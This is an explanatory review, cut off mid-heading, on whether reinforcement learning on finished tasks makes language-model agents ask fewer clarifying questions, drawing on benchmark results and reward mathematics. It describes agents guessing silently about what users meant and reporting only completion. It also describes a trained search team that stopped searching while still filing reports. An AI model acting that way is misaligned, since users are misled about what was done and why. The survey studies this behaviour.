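# Does agentic reinforcement learning make language models ask fewer clarifying questions?

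## Clarifying questions, agentic training and how asking is measured

A clarifying question asks the user for information needed to choose between readings of a request or to fill a gap in it. Conversational language models can easily ask such questions. Developers now also use these models to build agents, systems that work through a task over many steps, searching the web, editing files or operating applications on the user's behalf. Agents often act on a guess where a careful human assistant would have checked first. One suspected cause is reinforcement learning, the part of training that makes a model good at finishing tasks, but there are several rival explanations.

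*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday errands in simulated apps, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "return the shirt I bought last week". Suppose the order history shows two shirts from that week, one blue and one white. An agent that asks sends one message to find out which shirt the user means, waits for the answer, and returns the right one. An agent that states an assumption picks the blue shirt and reports the choice, so the user can catch a mistake, though perhaps only after the return has gone through. An agent that guesses silently also picks the blue shirt, but reports only that the return is complete. If the user was equally likely to mean either shirt, the silent guess is wrong half the time, and the user doesn't yet know when it is.

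Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, sorted the behaviour of research agents, which search the web and write long cited reports, into these same three classes. They removed details such as scope and technical terms from benchmark queries. On one set of queries with many details removed, GPT-5.4 with search tools asked in 18.1% of runs, stated an assumption in 7.6%, and showed no sign of noticing the gap in 74.3%. They label the last class "unaware", which is slightly too strong, since an agent could notice a gap without writing it down. In three of four conditions, answer quality fell more in runs that stated an assumption than in runs that showed no sign of noticing the gap, possibly because agents mention a gap mainly when it is serious.

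### Asking, seeking permission and abstaining

An underspecified task is one whose instructions omit, or leave ambiguous, something that affects what counts as success. Definitions vary a little. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for omissions, and by its definition the shirt request would be semantically ambiguous instead, while *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for both. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is stricter and counts a task as underspecified only if the missing information would stop an expert from producing a successful solution.

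Asking for permission differs from asking a clarifying question. If the user wants a replacement shirt and its price has gone up, the agent may know which shirt to buy but still check that the user accepts the new price. The agent lacks the authority to accept it, and inferring the user's intentions better would not give it that authority. An agent that refuses declines the task without asking the user for anything. Abstention is a broader term for declining to give a definite answer, whether by saying "I don't know", noting that information is missing or asking a question.

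These distinctions matter because published scores mix them. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accepts either a refusal or a clarifying question as the right response to a task the agent should not carry out, so an agent could do well on those tasks without asking any questions. Each is paired with a task the agent should carry out, which penalizes refusing everything. The "clarification rate" in *AM-Bench* counts requests for permission together with requests for information. The "clarification score" in *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well coding agents answer questions about what a simulated client wants after interviewing that client. Because the agents are instructed to clarify the critical details, a high score is not evidence that they would have asked unprompted.

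### What each stage of training rewards

Training runs through several stages, and for each it helps to know what earns reward and whether anyone is there to answer a question.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, with no task and no user. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train it to imitate examples of good replies. The user exists only as text in these examples, and the model learns to ask questions if the examples contain them. In preference training, people (or models standing in for them) compare candidate replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Raters may prefer a question to other replies, but they usually judge it before anyone has answered it. These stages produce a chat-tuned model, which is trained to give good replies in conversation.

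In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of imitating examples, and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program or answer key determines the reward, for example by checking a sum or running tests on code. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final result passes such a check. The training problems are usually self-contained, with no user for the model to talk to.

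Agentic reinforcement learning extends this to training in which a model takes many steps with tools and earns reward for the result. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) gives a compact formal version. An attempt is a sequence of actions and observations,

y = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T),

and training adjusts the model to maximise the expected value of R(y), where R(y) depends on whether the final answer matches the correct one. Each action is either a tool call or a "finish" that submits an answer. Nothing in that list is a message to a user, so unless a developer supplies a tool that reaches one, the model cannot practise asking at all.

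Other set-ups include a user. *MUA-RL* (2025) distinguishes attempts that use only text, attempts that use tools, and attempts that use tools and include a user who replies along the way. It trains on the last kind but rewards only the outcome, giving 1 if the agent fulfils the task and 0 otherwise. Rewards also vary between methods. *Agent World Model* (2026) adds a penalty for malformed tool calls, and *CM2* (2026) replaces the outcome check with a checklist of desired behaviours for each turn. "Agentic reinforcement learning" therefore covers a range of methods, and a finding about one may not apply to another. Wen and colleagues note that developers typically train research agents on fully specified queries. Such queries leave little worth asking about, even when a user is available to answer.

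### Measures of asking

The simplest measure is the ask rate, the share of tasks in which the model asks the user at least one question. The overall rate means little on its own. The difference between the rate on underspecified tasks and the rate on clear ones shows whether the model can tell the two kinds of task apart.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues provide the data for such a split. They took 500 real software bug reports, had a model write a vague summary of each, and randomly gave agents either the original report or the summary. Some agents received a neutral instruction that they could ask if anything was unclear, and others received a strong one that asking was critical to success. The rates below are calculated from the error rates they report.

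| Model | Instruction | Asks when vague | Asks when clear | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 56% | 8% | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 82% | 3% | 79 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | Neutral | 69% | 30% | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Neutral | 43% | 46% | −3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 94% | 93% | 1 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Either | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Under the neutral instruction DeepSeek-v2 asked about more of the vague reports than Claude Sonnet 4 did, yet it was worse at telling vague from clear. Under the strong one, Llama asked nearly always and Qwen never, and neither could tell the difference. (The experiment looked only at the first three turns, so a question that came late in the work did not count.)

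An overall ask rate hides all of this. Imagine 100 tasks, 20 of them underspecified, and a model that asks in 58. After further training it asks in 22. Here are two ways that could happen:

| | Asks on 20 vague tasks | Asks on 80 clear tasks | Ask rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 18 | 40 | 58% | 31% | 90% |
| After, better judgment | 18 | 4 | 22% | 82% | 90% |
| After, worse judgment | 2 | 20 | 22% | 9% | 10% |

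Precision is the share of the model's decisions to ask that were warranted, and recall is the share of cases warranting a question in which the model asked. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) computes both by treating the decision to ask as a yes-or-no prediction that the task is underspecified. Recall is then the ask rate on underspecified tasks, while precision also depends on the share of tasks that are underspecified. With 50 underspecified tasks and 50 clear ones, the "before" model's precision would be 64% instead of 31%, with no change in its behavior.

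Both measures also work question by question, which suits long tasks with several gaps. Each task in Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues' *HIL-BENCH* (2026) has three to five hidden "blockers", pieces of information the agent cannot do without. Precision is the fraction of questions that target a blocker, and recall is the fraction of blockers that the questions resolve. The headline score, Ask-F1, is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has 80% recall, 8% precision and an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both had 54.3% precision, but GPT-5.4 resolved 22.7% of the blockers and Claude resolved 61.2%. One weakness of precision is that any question missing from the designers' list counts as a waste, so Chen and colleagues keep precision out of their main score.

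Measuring what clarifying questions achieve requires someone to answer them. Researchers usually give the agent an ask-user tool, a function it can call to ask the user a question during a task. A user simulator, which is a second language model playing the user, answers from the full instructions. The simulators seem accurate enough, since Chen and colleagues checked 312 replies by hand and found four wrong. They may still be more patient than real people, a limitation Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge in their own simulator.

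When models can get answers to their questions, researchers can divide the gain in success by the number of questions asked. Pu and colleagues did this on 100 underspecified tool-use tasks, counting a task as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Access to a simulated user raised the success rates of both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 by 32 percentage points. Claude asked 186 questions, gaining 0.17 points per question, while GPT-5.2 asked far more and gained 0.07 per question. Training can improve this efficiency, though the improvement would look like a decline if only the number of questions were counted. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a small model, trained to ask about software tasks, that matched GPT-5's results with 41% fewer questions.

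### The causal question

Even on underspecified tasks, a falling ask rate may be harmless, because agents can fill some gaps correctly without asking. Pu and colleagues deleted information from each task, ran agents on it, and labelled the gap "benign" if the agents reliably filled it in themselves and "outcome-critical" if every attempt failed. Asking about a benign gap takes the user's time without improving the result.

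What counts as harmless depends on the agent, and training changes the agent. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, make this exact. They define the value of asking about some item z, at a point h in the interaction, for an agent with its current way of behaving π, as

g_π(h, z) = Q_π(h, z) − V_π(h).

Q is the expected success if the agent first asks about z, and V is the expected success if it carries on without asking. If an agent succeeds 50% of the time by guessing and 95% of the time with an answer, asking raises its success rate by 45 points. If training lifts the success rate of guessing to 90%, the same question adds only 5 points, and a considerate agent might well skip it. Training can also make asking more useful. An agent that uses answers poorly, succeeding 60% of the time with one and 50% without, gains only 10 points from asking, but it gains much more once it learns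 to use the answers.

So the tasks that matter most for the argument are those where guessing rarely works. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that reference models passed at most 5% of the time without the ask-user tool. If a model doesn't ask questions on these tasks, better guessing is unlikely to be the reason.

The comparison also has to use the same harness, which is the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools and stopping rules. When Huang, Li and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses, the average clarification rate was 26.6% in one harness and between 8.5% and 10.7% in the other three, a wider spread than they found between models. Comparing a chat-tuned model in a chat window with a newer agent in a coding tool changes the model, the harness and the tasks at once. A better comparison would use copies of the same model's weights saved just before and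 just after agentic reinforcement learning, known as checkpoints. Both would run in the same harness, on the same tasks and with the same simulated user, to test whether the training makes the model ask less often where asking would help.

Four explanations compete for the behaviour people observe, and they predict different things.

- Rewarding only finished tasks trains questions away. Recall should then fall during agentic training, including on tasks where a guess almost never succeeds.
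- Agents have become better at working out what users mean. Questions should then disappear mainly where success without them has risen.
- The ability to ask survives but needs an invitation. A plain instruction or an ask-user tool should then bring the questions back, and they should be good ones.
- Users and raters prefer agents that don't ask. The decline should then show up in preference training or in the instructions developers write for their products, with or without an outcome reward.

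More than one of these could be true of the same agent.

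## How often chat models and agents ask

Chat-tuned models rarely ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. They are the obvious baseline because, if agentic reinforcement learning makes models ask fewer questions, they should have asked more before it.

### Chat models on ambiguous questions

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten chat models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. The Claude models asked clarifying questions most often, but on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Nearly every other reply gave an answer. The models asked even less often when the prompt included relevant Wikipedia passages.

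When Su and Cardie had the models judge whether a question was ambiguous rather than answer it, most caught 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions, though they also flagged many clear ones. Su and Cardie suspect that training on human ratings taught the models not to mention ambiguity they could detect, but they trained no models to test this. Their set-up also gave the models little reason to ask, because the prompt told them to answer and a user could correct a wrong guess about a film with one more message.

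Changing the prompt can take a model from never asking to always asking. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small chat model that Su and Cardie also used, on questions about financial tables. A typical ambiguous question asks for an amount without giving the year, when the table covers two years. The model never asked for clarification when prompted to answer directly, and always did when given a template that puts a question before every answer. When the prompt let it choose at each turn, it asked often, but less often on ambiguous questions (32.9%) than on clear ones (41.0%).

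People may not ask often either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examines dialogues in which a human builder follows another person's instructions. It reports only one case in which a builder's later question came close to addressing an ambiguous reference. The builders usually acted without asking, even though the unresolved ambiguity sometimes forced a clarification later. A language model given the same dialogues sometimes asked, for instance by offering two possible meanings of "the previous one".

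### Agents without an instruction to ask

For *AM-Bench*, Huang and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 48 practical tasks, such as setting file permissions or writing a sales report. One version is complete. In each of the six underspecified versions, the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. In one task, the complete request is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. When the goal is ambiguous, the request is for "a suitable summary" of the file. When the goal is missing, the request includes the file's name and some restrictions, but no instruction about what to do.

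Five models from 2026 attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all. Agents asked at least one question (or requested permission) in 13.8% of the underspecified runs. The average for individual models ran from 6.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 18.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. What was missing made a larger difference than which model was running:

| What the request leaves unclear | Asks if ambiguous | Asks if missing | Succeeds if ambiguous | Succeeds if missing |
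|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 13.2% | 31.8% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context | 11.7% | 15.6% | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 5.8% | 4.9% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

In the missing-goal row, where nothing told agents what the user wanted, they still asked in fewer than a third of runs. Nobody answered their questions, so the runs that asked mostly failed. Excluding those runs, the published figures imply that agents succeeded about 16% of the time, compared with 76.5% when the instructions were complete. Correct guesses therefore can't explain most of the runs in which agents didn't ask. Agents that gave up didn't always ask a question either. In the diagnostic runs of GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, 112 of 141 missing-goal runs broke no rules but left the task unfinished, and only 55 of those included a question.

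The low rates for missing constraints are weaker evidence, because an agent may have no reason to suspect that a constraint exists. The complete version of one scheduling task forbids the agent to open certain private files. The missing-constraint version drops the ban and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", but the scoring still counts opening those files as a violation.

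Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, found similar reluctance in agents that search the web. Their benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that each require a chain of lookups. Every chain contains one to three ambiguous steps, 463 in total, where a description fits several candidates or includes a false detail. At each step the agent can search, ask a simulated user or answer. A neutral prompt says nothing about ambiguity, while a guided one warns that the question may be ambiguous and tells the agent to ask when necessary. These are the results for six of the eleven models:

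| Model | Questions per task, neutral | Questions per task, guided | Final answer correct, neutral | Final answer correct, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.84 | 1.40 | 43.1% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.81 | 1.40 | 40.8% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.64 | 1.10 | 35.5% | 38.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.61 | 1.10 | 16.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.58 | 1.05 | 39.8% | 38.9% |
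| Qwen3.6 Max | 0.07 | 0.42 | 12.3% | 14.6% |

The average task has 2.2 ambiguous steps, but with the neutral prompt every model averaged less than one question per task. Some agents went wrong before reaching the later steps, so they had fewer chances to ask. Doubao asked twelve times as often as Qwen with this prompt. The guided prompt roughly doubled the average across the ten models with usable results, from 0.55 to 1.05 questions per task, though Doubao still asked more than three times as often as Qwen.

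More questions didn't always help. Claude asked nearly twice as often under the guided prompt but got slightly fewer final answers right. MiniMax asked about as often as Claude did with the neutral prompt, but only 60.7% of its questions led it past the step it was on, compared with 88.3% of Claude's. Qwen rarely asked, but 89.5% of its questions did so, the highest share of any model.

Agents succeeded more often when they asked. On a shared set of 146 ambiguous steps, nine models passed 93.4% of the steps on which they searched and then asked, 56.5% of those on which they guessed straight away, and 51.9% of those on which they kept searching and then guessed. The gap probably overstates how much asking helps, because each model chose when to ask and the simulated user had a clue written to resolve that exact ambiguity. Tao and colleagues interpret the repeated searches as a sign that an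 agent had already found several candidates and still failed to ask. The results are consistent with that, but harder steps would also produce more searching and more failures.

### Agents with an instruction to ask

Two benchmarks of coding agents report much higher numbers, for how well agents clarify when told to.

The 100 tasks in *SWE-Clar* come from real jobs on the freelancing site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. Li and colleagues have the agent interview a simulated client and decide when to stop. One run then builds the software, and a separate run starting from the same interview answers questions about what the client wants. The nine models scored between 71.8% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 87.5% (GPT-6 Astra) on those questions.

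Only part of that score comes from asking, since Luna still scored 41.4% without any interview. The brief and the supplied files reveal some of the answer. The interview matters far more for the finished software, which passed every test on 6% of tasks without an interview, 49% with one, and 75% when Luna received the complete requirements at the start.

The gap between 49% and 75% suggests that agents stop asking too soon, and the interview records support this. The agents could ask as many questions as they wanted, but when they chose to stop, the client had fully disclosed only 33.6 to 53.7% of the requirements missing from the brief, depending on the model. An agent can work out some of the rest, but evidently not all of it. Instructing agents to ask questions gets them to start asking but doesn't ensure that they ask enough.

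Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, used smaller problems. They rewrote each of 750 programming exercises in three ways, leaving out the goal, leaving out technical requirements, or replacing precise terms with vague ones ("organize" for "sort"). The system prompt instructed the agent to ask about anything unclear and not to guess. A script answered any question that matched a prepared list and otherwise told the agent to follow standard practice.

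Over a conversation of up to five turns, the eleven agents recovered anywhere from 38.5% to 95.1% of the missing requirements. CodeLlama-70B, a model from January 2024, came last, and GPT5-Coder came first. Their opening questions differed much less, covering between 77% and 87% of the key points an annotator had listed. (The breakdown by type of vagueness prints identical figures for two different measures, so only the overall scores are usable.)

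Some of the newest coding agents recovered the most, which suggests that training on finished tasks did not destroy the ability to ask. This result doesn't show whether they would have asked without the instruction.

### How much of the rate belongs to the harness

The harness averages in *AM-Bench* hide larger differences for individual models. These are each model's ask rates, averaged over the six underspecified versions:

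| Model | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.6% | 9.5% | 33.0% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.9% | 13.4% | 47.3% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1% | 9.6% | 10.5% | 19.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7% | 10.4% | 32.1% | 5.9% |

With the same weights, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 3.0% of its runs in OpenClaw and 47.3% in NullClaw. GPT-5.6 Sol asked nearly twice as often in OpenClaw as in NullClaw. Sol therefore asked six times as often as DeepSeek in OpenClaw, but DeepSeek asked more than four times as often as Sol in NullClaw, so testing the models in only one of the two would give a misleading comparison.

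NullClaw's average is far above those of the other three harnesses. Without it, the models differ from one another more than the harnesses do. Individual models still vary across the remaining three harnesses. Sol's rate doubles from NanoBot to OpenClaw, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's more than quadruples from OpenClaw to NanoBot, but these shifts mostly cancel in the averages. Excluding NullClaw also moves DeepSeek V4 Pro from first to fourth of the five models, at 8.4%, and puts Sol first, at 14.0%.

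It isn't clear why NullClaw prompts so many questions. Its settings differed from the others' in several ways, including disabled memory and tighter limits on what the agent could do unaided. Codex ran in a non-interactive mode with its approval prompts switched off, which may have discouraged questions, though its average was no lower than NanoBot's or OpenClaw's. The agents also had only five minutes per run. About 17% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's underspecified runs timed out, and some of those might have included a question if given more time.

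*ClarEval* has a smaller example of this. GPT-5 recovered 74.8% of the missing requirements in Codex and 39.6% in Aider, another coding harness. Its opening questions were about equally good in both, so the difference arose later in the conversation, when the harness has more influence over what the model sees and when it stops.

Two models also learned less about the client's requirements when they could ask questions while coding instead of interviewing the client first. In Li and colleagues' rerun of *SWE-Clar*, Luna's score on those requirements fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, and the share of its projects that passed every test fell from 49% to 26%. GLM-5.3 Flash dropped further, from 73.2% to 50.9% on requirements and from 39% to 13% on projects that passed every test. They think agents probably confuse old assumptions with new answers when the two are interleaved. Most agents in ordinary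 use don't have a separate interview either.

### Why a chat model is a poor baseline for an agent

The chat models asked for clarification on at most 5% of ambiguous questions, while the agents in *AM-Bench* did so in 13.8% of underspecified runs. These rates can't be used to support or reject the training explanation, which predicts that agents ask less than chat models, because almost everything differs between the two cases.

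The chat models and agents received different kinds of requests. A model can answer "Who played Annie?" by picking one of a few reasonable answers or listing them all, but a request that names a file and gives no instruction has no reasonable answer. The agents also had more chances to ask, since their runs averaged between seven and ten turns and one question in any turn counted, while the chat models had only one reply.

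The instructions also differed, since Su and Cardie's prompt told the models to answer, while DiscoBench's neutral prompt left the decision to the agent. A prompt changed Qwen2.5-7B's behavior so much that this difference alone could produce a gap larger than the one between 5% and 13.8%. The available tools could also produce a gap that large. In a chat window, every reply reaches the user, so a model can ask a question simply by replying. An agent may have an explicit option to ask, as in DiscoBench, or may have to stop working and write a message that nobody will answer, as in *AM-Bench*.

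Finally, Su and Cardie tested models as old as GPT-3.5, while the agents use models from 2026, with different training data and probably very different sizes. Size or general capability may itself affect how often a model asks. GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost about a twentieth as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol in *SWE-Clar*, asked half as often in *AM-Bench*. Sorting models into "chat" and "agentic" is also partly guesswork, because a model's name doesn't show how much agentic reinforcement learning it received.

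*Clarify When Necessary* (2023) compares LLaMA-2 with LLaMA-2-Chat, the chat-tuned version of the same model. Both models attempted ambiguous tasks with and without the answer to a clarifying question. Chat tuning changed their overall performance, but the benefit of having the answer stayed about the same. This result concerns how well the models use answers, not whether they choose to ask, and it predates agentic training. The four agent benchmarks show that agents seldom ask unless told to, and that the rate varies widely with the model, the prompt and the harness. But none of them compares versions of the same model with and without agentic training, so they can't show whether that training lowered the rate.

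## The case that rewarding finished tasks trains questions away

Several researchers who study clarifying questions think agents ask too few because of the rewards that developers use in training. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) write that human developers naturally ask about a vague request, while current agents are "largely optimized for autonomous execution". Trinh and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks give agents complete instructions and check only the result, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one that asked about it. They think training has a similar gap, because it optimizes for task completion and human preference, and "neither penalizes an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem". They also quote a 2025 post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who complained that agents "don't ask humans, lack the right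 context, and try to one-shot everything".

This argument has a weaker form, that training never teaches a model when to ask, and a stronger form, that training makes a model ask less than it did before. Trinh and colleagues mostly support the weaker claim, since they suspect that the judgment about when to ask is "undertrained". *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly says that developers primarily train language models to answer questions, not to work out when they need clarification. That would be just as true of a chat-tuned model. Only the stronger claim predicts that a model will ask fewer questions as agentic reinforcement learning proceeds. Tests of fully trained agents can't distinguish the two claims, but some simple mathematics shows when the stronger one should hold.

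### When asking pays

Suppose an agent has an underspecified task and two options. It asks the user with probability p and guesses with probability 1 − p. If asking earns r_ask on average and guessing earns r_guess, the expected reward is

J = p·r_ask + (1 − p)·r_guess.

Training changes p indirectly. The model computes a score for each option, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With two options this gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the score for asking minus the score for guessing. A small increase in z raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

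dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(r_ask − r_guess).

Training makes asking more likely if r_ask is larger than r_guess, and less likely if r_ask is smaller. The factor p(1 − p) affects only how fast this change happens. It is largest when the agent asks half the time and close to zero when the agent almost always or almost never asks.

Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) define the same difference in *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Effective Agentic Visual Tool Use*. Their models answer questions about images and can first call a tool, for example to zoom in or read text. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the difference is the probability of a correct answer after a tool call minus the probability of a correct answer without one.

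Most agentic training has no user to answer questions. If asking a question ends the attempt, r_ask is 0. If guessing works half the time, r_guess is 0.5, so r_ask − r_guess is −0.5 and training lowers the ask rate. If each update moves z by exactly the gradient, the ask rate falls from 50% to 10% in about 27 updates and reaches 1% after roughly 190 more.

The pressure against asking is weaker if the agent can continue after an unanswered question, since it then loses only a turn. The pressure also nearly disappears on tasks where guessing almost never works, because a guess and an unanswered question both get almost no reward. If agents stop asking on those tasks too, the habit must carry over from tasks where acting succeeds, including fully specified ones. The formula doesn't cover this carryover, but it is plausible because the same weights produce the behavior on every task. An agent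 might instead learn that questions are useless only when nobody replies, and still ask when a user is present.

The result changes if a user answers. Suppose an answer raises the success rate to 90% and each question reduces the reward by c, so that r_ask is 0.9 − c. With c = 0.05, the reward is 0.85 for asking and 0.5 for guessing. The same outcome reward now makes questions more common, and would do so for any penalty below 0.4. An outcome reward therefore suppresses questions only when a question can't improve the outcome, or improves it by less than the penalty.

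If the reward depends only on success, c is just the lost time and the risk of running out of turns. Some developers explicitly penalize questions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) includes a comparison in which the agent's reward is the value of its final clinical decision minus a fixed penalty for each request for information. This reward doesn't indicate which request changed the decision. The paper warns that training can then favor procedures that make few requests but are unreliable, such as committing after one question.

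Tasks with several gaps make this worse. Suppose a task has four blockers and the agent has to resolve all of them, as in *HIL-BENCH*. The agent asks about each one independently with probability p, and succeeds 90% of the time if it asks about all four. One question helps only if the agent also asks the other three, which happens with probability p³. At p = 0.3, a question adds about 0.024 to the expected reward, less than a penalty of 0.05 for asking it. At p = 0.5, it adds about 0.11. The break-even point is near p = 0.38, so training would push an agent that starts below it towards never asking and one that starts above it towards asking about everything.

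The value of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes an experiment that gave agents missing information at controlled points in a task. Information about the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, while information about the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. If an agent tends to ask about the goal late, those questions would not increase its reward in training, even if the same questions would have done so at the start.

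Finally, suppose a user is available but only a share q of the tasks is ambiguous, and the agent can't tell which. Asking adds 0.4 to the success rate on ambiguous tasks and nothing on clear ones, but carries a penalty of c on every task. The average gain from asking is 0.4q − c, so with c = 0.05, asking helps only if q exceeds 12.5%. If 10% of tasks are ambiguous, training discourages questions, even though asking on an ambiguous task has a net gain of 0.35. If 20% are ambiguous, training encourages the agent to ask on every task, even clear ones.

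Agents that can partly tell ambiguous tasks from clear ones do better. Say 10% of tasks are ambiguous, and the agent suspects ambiguity in 80% of those and in 20% of the clear ones. About 31% of the tasks it suspects are then ambiguous, which makes them worth asking about. Under 3% of the rest are ambiguous, so asking about those isn't worthwhile. Su and Cardie's chat models could often spot ambiguity, so it is too pessimistic to assume that agents can't detect it at all. But partial detection helps only if the training data contains some ambiguous tasks. According to Wen and colleagues, developers typically train research agents on fully specified queries, which put q close to zero.

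Cui and colleagues similarly conclude that, for visual tools, an outcome reward reinforces useful calls only if training includes failures that a call can fix. So they keep the outcome reward and change the mix of training questions. At least 40% of the questions they sample come from a group on which some tool raised the model's success rate by 50 points or more in initial tests. They report that rewarding calls directly, based on how much each should help, can produce models that call tools almost always or almost never.

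### When no attempt contains a question

The formula uses average rewards, but real training works from samples. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and training compares their rewards. The score for attempt i is

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

Training then makes the text of attempts with positive scores more likely and that of attempts with negative scores less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If no attempt asks a question, guesses are scored only against other guesses, so the group provides no evidence of whether a question would have earned the full reward.

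The chance of this is (1 − p) raised to the number of attempts, and it grows quickly as questions become rare:

| Ask rate | No question in 5 attempts | No question in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 3% |
| 5% | 77% | 44% |
| 1% | 95% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% |

Groups without questions can still lower the ask rate a little. When training makes a successful guess more likely, it makes everything else the model could have written at that point less likely, including a question.

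It is therefore easier to train an agent to stop asking questions than to train it to start again. Suppose a developer first trains an agent with no user to answer it, until it asks questions in 0.1% of attempts, and then adds a simulated user who answers perfectly. With five attempts per task, only about one task in 200 will produce a question that training can reward.

Li, Wu and Meng faced this problem when they trained a model to ask questions. They reward each question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, which provides "no signal when a rollout contains no clarification" (a rollout is one attempt). So they added a bonus of 0.3 for asking when a query is ambiguous and a penalty of 0.3 for failing to ask. This still requires at least one attempt to include a question. If none of the five attempts at an ambiguous query does, each loses 0.3,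 and subtracting the group's average cancels the penalty. Their model did learn to ask, although its starting version never asked in tests, so some of its attempts in training must have included questions. A model that never asks in tests can therefore still get a signal in training.

Training a model on example conversations before reinforcement learning can teach it to ask the missing questions. *UserRL* (2025) reports better results when supervised fine-tuning comes first, because reinforcement learning can then build on basic skills in dealing with users. *ASTER* (2026) reports a similar effect for tool use in mathematical problem-solving. Models first trained on examples with few tool calls used tools only superficially and improved less under reinforcement learning, while models first trained on examples with nine or more calls kept using them. If questions behave like tool calls, two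 developers could use the same outcome reward and get different results because one started with a model that asked more often.

### A search agent that stopped searching

In one experiment, agents lost a different way of gathering information while training on final answers. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MultiAgent-OPD*, built a team in which a leader splits up a question, searchers look for facts and write reports, and an answerer replies. One small language model plays all three roles. In one variant, they rewarded the searchers only for the team's correct final answers, using GRPO. They tested it on the same 1,000 questions every 100 training steps:

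| Training step | Runs with no search | Runs that gave a final answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2% | 64.8% | 27.0% |
| 200 | 0.4% | 78.8% | 30.9% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 49.9% | 26.0% |
| 400 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 21.8% |
| 500 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 19.2% |

Between steps 300 and 400, the share of runs without a search rose from 0.5% to 100%. In a later test of 20,000 runs, the searchers ran no searches, but 99.5% of the runs contained reports. The trained team averaged 17.8% correct across seven datasets, compared with 28.6% for the same team without training.

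The rise in finished answers fits the idea of training for completion, but average reward alone gave the agent no reason to stop searching. At step 300, when it still searched, half the runs gave no final answer and so earned nothing. By step 400, when it no longer searched, nearly all of them gave one, but the answers were so much less often right that the overall share of correct answers fell. Perhaps searching runs got even worse between the two checkpoints, until answering from memory became the better option.

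Another possibility is that the reward didn't show which searches helped. Sun and colleagues point out that every searcher in an attempt gets the same score, whether or not the leader passes its report to the answerer. And because all three roles share weights, training one role changes the others. The searching stopped even though the leader earned a small bonus for search activity. A simpler team, which had no leader and gave the small search bonus to the searcher itself, kept searching about 2.9 times per question. That team differed in both structure and reward, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. Sun and colleagues conclude that final-answer rewards failed to sustain searching in this set-up, but say the result doesn't isolate the effect of each training choice.

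Searching also differs from asking. A search engine is always available in training, but usually nobody is there to answer a question. An agent that skips a search can often rely on facts it learned in pretraining, but pretraining didn't teach it what this particular user wants. Search agents also search routinely, while chat-tuned models start out asking few questions. The experiment does show that a model can stop gathering information during training on final answers, even when the source is available and the answers get worse. But it tested only one variant of one small model, so it can't show how often this happens.

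### What the view predicts

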